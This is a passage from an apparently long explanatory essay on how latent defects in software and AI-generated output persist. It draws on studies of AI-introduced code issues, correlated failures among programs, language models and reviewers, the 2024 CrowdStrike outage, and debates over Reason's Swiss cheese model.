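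This is hypothetical, but AI could slow the removal of defects in this way without writing worse code. The effect would matter most for programs that replace a widely used product, and less for small tools that nobody would otherwise have had.

Security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, also disappear at uneven rates. The Shape of Code blog post *Good enough reliability models* plots the time between the version that introduced each publicly listed flaw and the version that fixed it. The number of flaws remaining falls fairly steeply for the first 1,000 days and then more slowly for more than 16 years. Like Adams's data, the plot omits flaws that nobody has found.

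### How long AI-introduced defects last

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* is the largest study of what happens to AI-introduced defects over time. It covers 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public software projects. Each commit carried an explicit sign that one of five AI assistants had helped write it. The researchers ran automatic analysers on the code before and after each commit to find the issues it introduced, then checked whether each issue was still present in the project's latest version. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present.

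| Time since introduction | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues that survives hardly depends on their age. The most likely explanation is that developers remove most issues within weeks and then mostly leave the rest alone. If every issue had the same removal rate, and those in the youngest group were six weeks old on average, the rate that left 21.3% of that group would leave only about one in 10,000 after nine months. More than one in five remained. But the four groups contain different issues from different periods, so changes in the assistants or the projects could also have affected the pattern.

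Individual errors vary just as much in how long they last. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a block of code in a web-archiving program that silently ignored every error, and developers fixed it within hours. An undefined variable in another project lasted 42 days. In December 2024, an agent called Devin added a request to a search service without a time limit, so the program may wait forever if the service doesn't respond. That flaw was still there when the researchers checked in 2026. It is latent because it has no effect while the search service is working.

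Most of the issues are much less serious. Code smells, such as unused variables, make up 89.3% of the issues the study found, and the survival rates combine them with correctness and security problems. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% to be real. The automatic tracking was right about whether the issue had survived in only 84.8% of the sample. The study counted an issue as gone if somebody deleted the whole file, which is reasonable for the equation above because deleted code can no longer fail.

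The study also reports that the number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. This is weak evidence that issues are accumulating, because the researchers checked survival only in the latest version of each project. The figures therefore appear to be a running total of the issues that survive today, counted by the date they were introduced. Such a total cannot fall, and it rises with the number of AI commits, which grew sharply from the middle of 2025.

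Whether AI increased the total stock also depends on how many old issues it removed. AI commits introduced 22,687 security issues, about 1.5 times as many as they fixed, so they fixed roughly 15,000. If security issues survived at the overall rate of 22.7%, about 5,000 of the new ones remain. If all 15,000 fixes removed issues that people had introduced, the stock would be about 10,000 lower than without AI. If the fixes only removed issues from earlier AI commits, it would be about 5,000 higher. The published totals don't separate these cases, so AI could have made the stock of security issues either larger or smaller.

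The study also has no human comparison group. The researchers decided against one because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to collect commits that people certainly wrote alone. The 22.7% is therefore not evidence that AI-introduced issues last longer than human-introduced ones.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares AI-produced code with human code, but it tracks lines of code rather than defects. It covers 648,959 lines added by 2,794 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept or reject, in 215 public projects. The researchers followed each line until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. Every line had at least five months of follow-up.

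Rahman and colleagues tested a common worry that AI code is "disposable", meaning that developers soon have to rewrite it. Frequent rewriting might help remove dormant defects, since a defect often disappears along with the line that contains it. But the study found no sign that developers changed agents' code sooner than human code in the same projects. When each pull request had equal weight, people had changed 34.5% of the human lines by the end of the study. The figure was 24.1% for assistants that work under a developer's supervision, mainly Copilot and Codex, and 38.0% for Devin, which works more independently.

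For all the agents together, the hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so at any given time, an agent-written line that hadn't yet been changed was about 17% less likely to be changed next than a human-written one. This could reflect better code or less attention. The reasons for changes were similar, with bug fixes making up 35.6% of the changes to agent code and 32.5% of the changes to human code.

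The difference depends partly on the method of calculation. If pull requests are not weighted equally, a few huge ones dominate and the difference is no longer statistically significant. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same team, shows that the result also depends on which folders are counted. About 34% of the human lines, but under 4% of the agent lines, were in folders for outside libraries and automatically generated files, which projects replace in bulk. Without equal weights, including those folders raised the modified share of human lines from 30.1% to 50.3%. The team concluded that agents' code lasted longer only for the supervised assistants, and only when pull requests were weighted equally.

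People wrote some of the "agent" lines. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 agent pull requests and found that agents had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, and that people had contributed to or entirely written many of the others.

Their attempt to predict changes is perhaps more useful for thinking about removal. A file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether somebody would change it than the code itself was. So a defect's chances of removal may depend more on where it is than on who wrote it. A defect in a file that people edit often has a good chance of being removed by accident, while one in an emergency routine that nobody has edited for years will probably still be there when the routine is needed.

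### Finding latent conditions in advance

Reason claimed that people can find latent failures before an accident, and warned that his theory would fail if they could find them only in hindsight. Software is a good place to test this, because researchers can run the same checks on thousands of programs before anything goes wrong.

On the simplest reading, the claim passes, because some latent defects can be found before an accident. The analysers in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* found the missing time limit without the search service having to fail first, and anyone could fix it today.

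But in some of the best-documented accidents, the main difficulty was that people had no reason to think a defect mattered, even though the information about it was available in advance. The Ariane engineers knew about the three unprotected variables, and any programmer at Knight Capital could have read the disused trading code.

James Reason's distinction between latent failures that people can find and triggers they cannot foresee doesn't quite hold for software, because engineers have to imagine the trigger to see that a defect is dangerous. This is easy for a missing time limit, since services often stop responding. But to see the danger of an unprotected variable, somebody had to imagine a rocket with a different trajectory. An inspector can therefore recognise a latent defect when its trigger is familiar, but may otherwise list it among thousands of harmless imperfections.

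Reason's answer was to look for general indicators of a system's health. Adams's data suggest that a count of known defects would be a poor one. Removing 61.6% of an IBM product's known defects, all from the two rarest groups, would have reduced its customers' failures by only 2.9%, while removing 1.4% of another product's defects could have prevented more than half its failures. The count might be a better guide to what happens when a system's use changes, since a change can make rare defects frequent, but Adams's figures don't cover that.

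Indicators of how an organisation handles safety may be more promising. Reason cited a 1983 study by Kjellén that compared safe and unsafe companies matched on other characteristics. Top management's concern for safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by an effective safety information system. This supports the idea of a general indicator, but the companies' safety records were already known when the comparison began, so hindsight could still have influenced it.

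In a stronger test, researchers would record the analysers' findings for thousands of projects today, use them to predict which projects will have serious failures, and check the predictions in five years. They would also need to compare these predictions with ones based on simpler measures, such as project size. If adding the findings did not improve the simpler predictions, Reason's warning would apply to the findings too, however many real defects they included.

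### AI systems as finders and repairers

AI systems can also help find defects, as Amazon Q did after the DynamoDB outage, and repair them, as many of the AI commits above did. If AI raised the removal rate by the same factor as the number of new defects, the stock would stay the same. In the earlier example, where the number added tripled to 3,000 a year, the removal rate would have to triple too, from 0.5 to 1.5.

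Even a good search tool will make some false reports, so its contribution to the removal rate depends on how many of its reports are real and how long they take to check. In the audit of clinical notes by Fox and colleagues, only about one in ten of the important errors that an AI model proposed held up under strict checking. If the same were true of 1,000 reported software defects, and each took an hour to check, a team with 200 hours to spare could expect to confirm about 20. The team might well have found more by carefully reviewing its alarm and shutdown code instead. Checking the reports would be a better use of time if the tool were right nine times out of ten, or if it supplied a short test that makes the program fail, since an engineer can run such a test in seconds.

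A correct report of a defect removes nothing until somebody writes a fix and installs it. Better searching can therefore leave the number of defects almost unchanged and only make more of them known. Suppose engineers can repair 1,000 defects a year and already know about 1,500. If a tool finds another 5,000, the engineers still repair 1,000. They may repair more important ones, which helps if they can tell which those are. If AI also writes the fixes, the limit becomes how quickly somebody can check and install them.

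**Repairs can introduce defects.** According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures were caused by earlier attempts to fix other failures. Brady and colleagues mention a common allowance for imperfect repair, taken from Adams's paper, which amounts to assuming that 100 repairs reduce the number of defects by only 85. Both can be true because use has already exposed the frequently triggered defects in old code, leaving mostly rarely triggered ones, while a defect in a new fix has not yet had that exposure and may be triggered often.

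Repairing very rare defects is riskier than it looks, because a repair can introduce a new defect that is triggered more often. Suppose a defect is triggered once in 5,000 years, and repairing it has a 15% chance of introducing one that is triggered once in 50 years. The old defect caused 0.0002 failures a year. The repair will add 0.003 a year on average (15% of 0.02), which is 15 times as many. With these numbers, fixing every rare defect would make the program less reliable.

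The comparison changes if the old defect could kill somebody and the new one would only misprint a date. It also changes if the defect is a security flaw, because an attacker who learns about it can trigger it deliberately, even if it would occur by chance only once in 5,000 years. Programmers can now catch many bad fixes by automatically rerunning all their old tests, and Brady and colleagues thought this practice made it reasonable to ignore the allowance for imperfect repair. But it protects only the code the tests cover, which usually excludes a rare defect and much of the code around it.

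AI review also needs something to compare the code with. Alenezi proposes a written specification of what the software must do and which rules it must never break. Automatic checks would reject any AI-written code that doesn't comply. He cites a reported 73% reduction in security defects when AI models had to follow written security rules based on known classes of weakness. If that result holds more widely, such rules would substantially reduce the number of new defects.

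But such rules can only exclude weaknesses that somebody has already described. The nightly backup in Paris matched its specification, and the specification for the Ariane measuring unit left out the new trajectory. A tool that compared either system with its documents would have reported no problem. An AI reviewer with broader knowledge might ask what happens when the company opens an office in another time zone, but it could also ask hundreds of other reasonable questions, and somebody would have to decide which ones to answer.

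AI is probably most useful for removing defects that follow a known pattern, and it could remove those considerably faster. The defects most likely to remain are rare, specific to one system, or not covered by any written requirement, and ordinary use is also slowest to expose these. A company's total number of defects could therefore fall while the number of these hard-to-find defects rose.

### Correcting the source leaves old errors in place

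Reason's advice to correct the type, or source, of failures suits many human errors, such as hurried acts under time pressure. If managers relieve the pressure, workers will commit fewer such acts the next day. The earlier acts ended with the shift, so they need attention only if they left damage behind.

Errors in stored AI output remain after a model's habit is corrected, so the correction reduces the term a in the equation but does not directly change N. If the company with 400 silent errors from such a habit removes them at a rate of 0.25 a year, about 311 will remain after one year and 115 after five. If the errors are in code that nobody edits and that rarely runs, the removal rate may be close to zero, and nearly all of them will remain.

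Replacing the model can also give the false impression that the problem is over. Pan and colleagues treat retraining an AI system as a repair, so engineers should record the change and retest the affected parts. These tests would cover the new version's behavior but not the thousands of files the old version wrote, which may still be running in systems the model's developer has never seen.

Correcting a template also leaves errors in the documents already made from it. Suppose an AI system drafts a template for maintenance instructions that omits the step of reopening a valve after a test, and a company uses it for 300 pumps. When an engineer corrects the template, the next instruction will be right, but the 300 existing ones will still omit the step. Some may be printed and hanging on a wall. Others may have gone to contractors, who added their own equipment numbers and saved them under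 new names.

To remove these errors, the company needs something like a product recall, which means knowing which outputs came from the faulty source, where the copies went, and who can correct each one. Many organisations will not have this information for AI output. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* could identify AI-written commits only where the tool had left its name or address in the project's history, and it notes that a lot of AI-assisted code has no such trace.

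Knowing the type of error makes the search easier. Once someone notices that a model tends to write code that silently ignores errors, a simple program can search all the company's code for that pattern, whoever wrote it, and find most of the 400 cases in an afternoon. The missing valve step is harder to find because no sentence in the instructions is wrong, so an engineer would have to compare each of the 300 instructions with the pump it describes.

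## When the safeguards share a weakness

The 300 faulty pump instructions would normally go through several checks before a technician followed one. Suppose there are three checks, and each misses 10% of errors. If the checks fail independently, together they miss only 0.1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Checks are independent if knowing that some of them missed an error doesn't change the chance that another misses it too. Independence is doubtful here, because anyone who reads only the steps on the page will find it hard to notice a missing step. Suppose 5% of errors are of a kind that none of the three checks can detect, and each check misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each check still misses 10% overall, but together they miss slightly more than 5%, about 50 times the 0.1% they would miss if they were independent. If the company measured each check separately, it could not tell whether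 they were independent.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components or defences fail together because they share a weakness. On Ariane 5, for example, the backup unit ran the same software as the main unit and shut down for the same reason. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) defends the Swiss cheese model and says that independent barriers are very unlikely to all fail at once. But he adds that barriers often aren't independent, and that the failure of one sometimes causes all the others to fail.

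### The Eckhardt–Lee result

Checkers can fail together even if they never communicate. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for programs that different people write separately to do the same job. The same reasoning applies to reviewers, tests and other checks.

Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen checker fails on a given case. It differs between cases, since most reviewers would notice a misspelt name and few would notice a missing valve step. The result follows in four steps:

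1. On one case, two checkers who work separately both fail with probability θ × θ, or θ².
2. Across all cases, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², written E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ, which measures how much θ differs from case to case, is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².
4. Therefore E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the joint failure rate found by multiplying the two checkers' average failure rates. Variance is never negative, so two randomly chosen checkers fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. They fail together exactly that often only if every case is equally hard.

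For example, suppose θ is 0.01 on 90% of cases and 0.5 on the other 10%. A single checker then misses 5.9% of cases on average. If we multiplied the two checkers' averages, we would expect both to miss 0.35% of cases. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, which is seven times as high. Hard cases make up 85% of the cases the first checker misses, so the second checker misses 43% of that group rather than 5.9%.

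| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.6% |

Extra checkers still help, but each one only halves the number of missed cases. If there are also cases that every checker misses, adding more checkers won't catch them.

A low failure rate doesn't remove the problem. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which each program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs and five programs vote on the answer. If the programs failed independently, voting would make failures more than 100,000 times rarer, but in their example voting made them only about 100 times rarer. They invented the distribution of hard cases because nobody had measured one.

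### The Knight–Leveson experiment

N-version programming means running several separately written programs and taking the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs in the Airbus A310's flap controls and in Swedish railway signalling. Many arguments for the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

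Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

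Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Based on their individual failure rates, only about 127 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent. Two cases caused eight programs to fail at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

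The experiment covered one small problem, and the programs had at most 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. However, the most experienced real-time programmer's program also shared several faults with other programs.

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

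In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, and that the critics had never tested their own programs for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough to establish independence, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, also rejected independence. The reply is convincing that the programs did not fail independently, but it doesn't show that a stricter process would make no difference. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that this would need a controlled experiment.

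N-version programming still improved reliability in their data, and they did not conclude that it is useless. The average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, and a majority vote among three programs failed about 40 times. If programs with these individual failure rates had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million cases, so a designer who assumed independence would have expected a system about 40 times as reliable as the real one.

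Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for very reliable systems, experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at all. Suppose two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, and no test could last long enough to confirm that.

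### Correlated errors between language models

Cost used to limit N-version programming, since five programs cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models make extra versions cheap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to test whether such versions fail independently. It points out that earlier research mostly measured how correct, varied or well written AI code is, which doesn't answer that question.

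The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took models' answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
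| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures are accurate only if all wrong answers are equally tempting, which they rarely are. People who took the same exam would probably also agree more often than chance, and the study has no human group for comparison. The measure also differs from the Eckhardt–Lee joint failure rate because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. It is still relevant to checking, since a checker that reaches the same wrong answer as the author will miss the error.

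Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore not be more reliable at checking one another. But part of the effect might come from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the study will count it as a shared error.

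Using a model from another company reduced shared errors only a little. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on Helm and 7 points more often on HuggingFace. Sharing a basic design raised agreement by about 8 points on HuggingFace.

The researchers then had some models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. This effect was strongest for models from the same company. Judges also underrated models that were more accurate than they were. A code reviewer can do more than compare answers, such as run the program, so these results don't give a failure rate for AI code review.

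### AI-written tests and AI review

Suppose a hospital wants a program that blocks painkiller doses above a limit, and the specification allows "four doses a day". The pharmacist who wrote it meant four doses in any 24-hour period, but an AI system writes code that resets the count at midnight. The AI then writes tests, which confirm that the program blocks a fifth dose on the same date and allows a first dose on the next. The error stays dormant until a patient receives four doses late one evening and the program allows four more just after midnight.

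These tests check that the code matches the AI system's interpretation of the limit. They cannot reveal that the interpretation is wrong, because the code and the tests are both based on it. A different model or a human tester could also read "a day" as a calendar date.

The evidence on this point is about people. Knight and Leveson describe a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing of eight versions of a program was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They thought it likely that people who write tests make the same mistakes as people who write programs. To measure this for AI, researchers could plant known misreadings in programs and compare how often they are caught by tests from the model that wrote the code, another model and a person. Measuring code coverage would not be enough, because the hospital's tests could run every line of the program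 and still miss the error.

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers repeat each other's criticisms more often than human reviewers do. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Three AI reviewers covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms.

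So a second AI reviewer repeats more of the first one's points than a human would. But low overlap doesn't prove that reviewers are independent. Two people who each choose three points from a long list of possible criticisms will seldom choose the same ones, even if both would miss the paper's worst flaw. The AI reviewers also made criticisms that the humans had not, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer to a human panel.

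Authors and reviewers at the AAAI-26 conference on AI had a similar impression of its trial of AI reviews. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. The survey measured opinions, and both studies concern papers, so neither shows how many defects an AI reviewer would miss in AI-written code.

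### Human review under growing volume

Human reviewers may notice different errors than AI reviewers do, but only if they have time to look. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

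The company reached its target after ten months. By then it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
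| A written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Any automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that a human reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Many of the added reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

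He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly. They called the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-authored changes also received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes, which doesn't suggest that reviewers were approving them without scrutiny.

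This is reasonable evidence that obvious faults did not surge immediately. It is much weaker evidence about dormant faults, as is Google's count of rollbacks, and He and colleagues state that their measures miss defects and incidents. A lenient reviewer can also keep the merge rate high. The company is a single case with unlimited AI budgets, and the changes it labelled as AI work may mostly have been safer ones.

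Heavy workload can also be a weakness that human reviewers share. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors in quiet weeks and 50% in busy ones, and half of all errors arrive in each kind of week. Each reviewer then misses 30% on average. If their misses were independent, 9% of errors would get past two reviewers, but because both are busy in the same weeks, 13% do. The mathematics is the same as before, but here θ varies with workload instead of the difficulty of the case.

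The same pressure exists outside software. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle, and predicts that AI systems will eventually both write and review papers. The company's figures show how a similar shift can begin without anyone deciding to end human review.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

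CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the update put more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts.

The defect had been on customers' machines since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new feature was defined with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, because the program didn't need to check the value. One of the updates on 19 July put a specific condition in that field. The program then tried to read the missing 21st value, read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

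Several defences could have caught the mismatch:

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Software that builds the program | It did not compare the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests | All the test content had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test | Its content accepted any value |
| Earlier updates on real machines | They also had a wildcard in the 21st field |
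| Validator that checks each update | It assumed the program would supply 21 values |
| Program on the customer's machine | It did not check that a value existed before reading it |

The automated tests, the stress test and the earlier updates never made the program read the 21st value. Because they shared this weakness, they were not three independent pieces of evidence that the feature worked, and repeating them would not have helped. The validator had a different weakness, because it checked updates against the same definition that engineers used to write them. An update could therefore match the definition and still crash the program.

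CrowdStrike's report doesn't attribute the defect to AI. Falcon uses AI to detect threats, but the company describes the content that failed as separate from the product's AI.

The failure was so large because the same program was running everywhere. Suppose a defect has one chance in 1,000 of being triggered on any machine each year. If the triggers are separate, about 8,000 of 8 million machines crash in a year, or 22 a day, and the supplier has time to find the cause. If a single update triggers the defect on every machine, nothing happens in most years and then 8 million machines crash at once. The average number of crashes is the same, but airlines and hospitals can replace one computer much more easily than all of them. Widely shared software therefore makes rare defects easier to discover, as Adams's IBM data suggest, but also lets one of them cause a disaster.

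### What different remedies leave unprotected

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to checkers drawn from the same population. Two checkers from different populations can do better than independence predicts if they find different cases hard. In the earlier example, suppose the second checker also has θ = 0.5 on 10% of cases, but a different 10%. Together they would miss only about 0.11% of cases, compared with 2.5% when they find the same cases hard and 0.35% under independence. The aim should therefore be to find checkers with different weaknesses, even if some are less accurate on their own.

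Adding a different AI model is the easiest way to try to get a safeguard with a different weakness. It can help if one model has a peculiar habit, such as silently ignoring errors. But changing companies had only a small effect in the study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that a new supplier is poor evidence of a different weakness. Both models may have learned from much of the same text, and both will read the same specification. A company could test a pair by giving both models the same known defects and counting how many both miss. If each misses 6% and both miss the same 3%, the second model is much less useful than its own score suggests.

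Formal proof does not depend on chosen test cases, because it shows that a program obeys a stated rule for every possible input. An attempt to prove that CrowdStrike's program never reads past the end of its data would have failed and exposed the defect, whatever the 21st field contained. But a proof that assumed the program would receive 21 values, as the validator did, would have succeeded and missed the defect. For the hospital, a proof could establish that the program never allows more than four doses on one date. Any error in the specification, or in anything else the proof assumes, would remain.

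One way to protect against a wrong specification is to write it twice. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically before any programming began. In another project, the same person wrote all three specifications, so they were not independent even though each was in a different language. Even two independent authors will miss an error in what the customer told them both.

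Human experts can question the specification itself. A pharmacist who saw the hospital's rule would probably ask what happens at midnight, because pharmacists learn the danger of giving doses close together. But the pharmacist needs to see the rule in a readable form and have time to think about it. Experts who trained together may also share a blind spot, and those who start from the same AI draft may share its omissions. Experts have limited time, so it is probably better for them to review the specification and the emergency functions than to approve every change.

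Staged release limits the damage from a defect even if nobody has found it beforehand. A supplier installs a change on a few machines, waits, and continues only if they keep working. CrowdStrike introduced this for its updates after the failure and gave customers more control over when they receive them. If the 19 July update had gone first to 1% of the machines, the company would have stopped after about 80,000 crashed, instead of 8 million.

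A staged release would have worked because the update triggered the crash almost at once. The defect itself had arrived in February, and a staged release then would have passed every stage. Watching 80,000 machines for a day gives about 219 years of running time. A defect triggered once in 5,000 years on any one machine has only about a 4% chance of appearing in that time, but across 8 million machines it would be triggered about 1,600 times a year. A longer wait would catch more such defects but would also delay urgent security fixes. No practical wait would reveal a defect that depends on a future date or a change in how customers use the program, because the first machines would run normally until then.

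## Criticisms of the Swiss cheese model and rival theories

A staged release, a second reviewer and a formal proof are all extra slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model. Several well-known safety researchers think the model is a poor guide to modern accidents, and some have proposed replacements. If they are right, adding slices may sometimes be the wrong response to errors in AI output.

### Dominoes and barriers

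Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who co-ran the Knight–Leveson experiment, is a harsh critic of the model. She considers it a new version of the domino model, which H. W. Heinrich introduced in the 1930s. Heinrich drew five dominoes, standing for a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident and the injury. When the first falls, it knocks over the rest. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) classes both models as linear chains of failure events.

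Larouzee and Le Coze quote her 2011 objections that the model assumes independent barriers, treats an operator's unsafe act as the final event, and ignores underlying causes other than a lack of barriers.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* makes a good case against event chains in general. It argues that the first event in a chain is an arbitrary choice, because an investigator can always go back another step. Investigators often stop at a cause that is familiar or politically convenient. In June 1972, for example, a DC-10's cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor gave way, along with the control cables that ran through it, but the pilot managed to land. Investigators recommended design changes, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door. In March 1974, a cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10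 near Paris, and 346 people died.

Reason would have made the same complaint, since blaming the baggage handler is a clear case of what he called tokenism. The DC-10 case therefore supports criticism of investigators who stop at the last person involved, but Reason was not one of them.

Hopkins replies to Leveson by separating two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause leads to the outcome as long as nothing else changes, as when the first domino in a row falls. If a necessary cause had been absent, the accident would not have happened. Each failed barrier in Reason's model is a necessary cause, and when one barrier fails, the next will normally hold. Every accident has an endless number of necessary causes, including the fact that an injured worker went to work that day instead of staying home. Hopkins wants investigators to concentrate on the causes that somebody can control.

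This answers the comparison with dominoes, but not the objection about independence. Hopkins says that dependence between barriers is not the model's fault, and nothing in Reason's theory requires the barriers to be independent. The theory even gives a reason to expect dependence, because one type of failure, such as poor training, can open holes in several slices at once. But the drawing shows separate slices with unconnected holes, which makes it easy to assume independence.

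### A still picture of a changing system

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, sorted accident models into three groups in 2004. In simple linear models, one event leads to the next. In complex linear models, among which he included Reason's, latent conditions combine with unsafe acts. In systemic models, causes and effects also influence each other.

Sidney Dekker, who directs a safety research laboratory at Griffith University, has a related objection. In a mostly affectionate essay in memory of Reason, he wrote that the model was "mostly mute about the processes behind the build-up of latent failures". Reason once drew a small mouse nibbling at a slice, but Dekker thought the picture still showed only the result of erosion, not how it happens.

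Dekker also describes what can happen when people take the slices literally. To stop staff from interrupting nurses who were preparing drugs, some hospitals put the nurses in booths or gave them bright vests that said "do not disturb". According to Dekker, colleagues then interrupted the nurses more, because they were easier to find. He gives no figures, but the example shows how people can react to a new defence in a way that defeats it. A drawing of fixed slices leaves out this reaction.

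Larouzee and Le Coze answer that, as far as they know, the critics discuss only the simplified drawing from Reason's 2000 article. His other diagrams were richer. One from 1995, which he soon abandoned, had separate paths for human error and for failed barriers, with two-way arrows to show feedback. Larouzee and Le Coze also consider the model systemic because it includes senior decision makers as well as front-line staff.

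Their finding is a fair defence of Reason, but less so of the 2000 drawing, which is the model most people use. Even the richer diagrams don't explain how quickly holes appear or close, a gap that Dekker correctly identifies. To work out whether dormant errors accumulate in software, one has to know how quickly they are introduced and removed, and Reason's theory does not supply those rates.

Hopkins is more successful against another of Dekker's arguments. Dekker holds that the model belongs to a Newtonian worldview in which every effect must have an equal cause, so a disaster must have a large cause. Hopkins points out that Newton's third law concerns forces. A finger that pulls a trigger feels an equal force in return, but that force is unrelated to how much harm the bullet does.

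Dekker and Hopkins also disagree about hindsight. Dekker doubts the value of looking back at accidents, because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that investigators only have to find out what would have prevented the accident, not predict anything, and he thinks hindsight helps with that. This is a good reply for accident investigations, but it doesn't support Reason's claim that people can find latent conditions before an accident.

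### What counts as a slice or a hole

Some researchers accept the theory but complain that the drawing doesn't define what a slice or a hole is in a real workplace. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Most respondents knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure, but only half understood that the arrow through the holes led to the risk of an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

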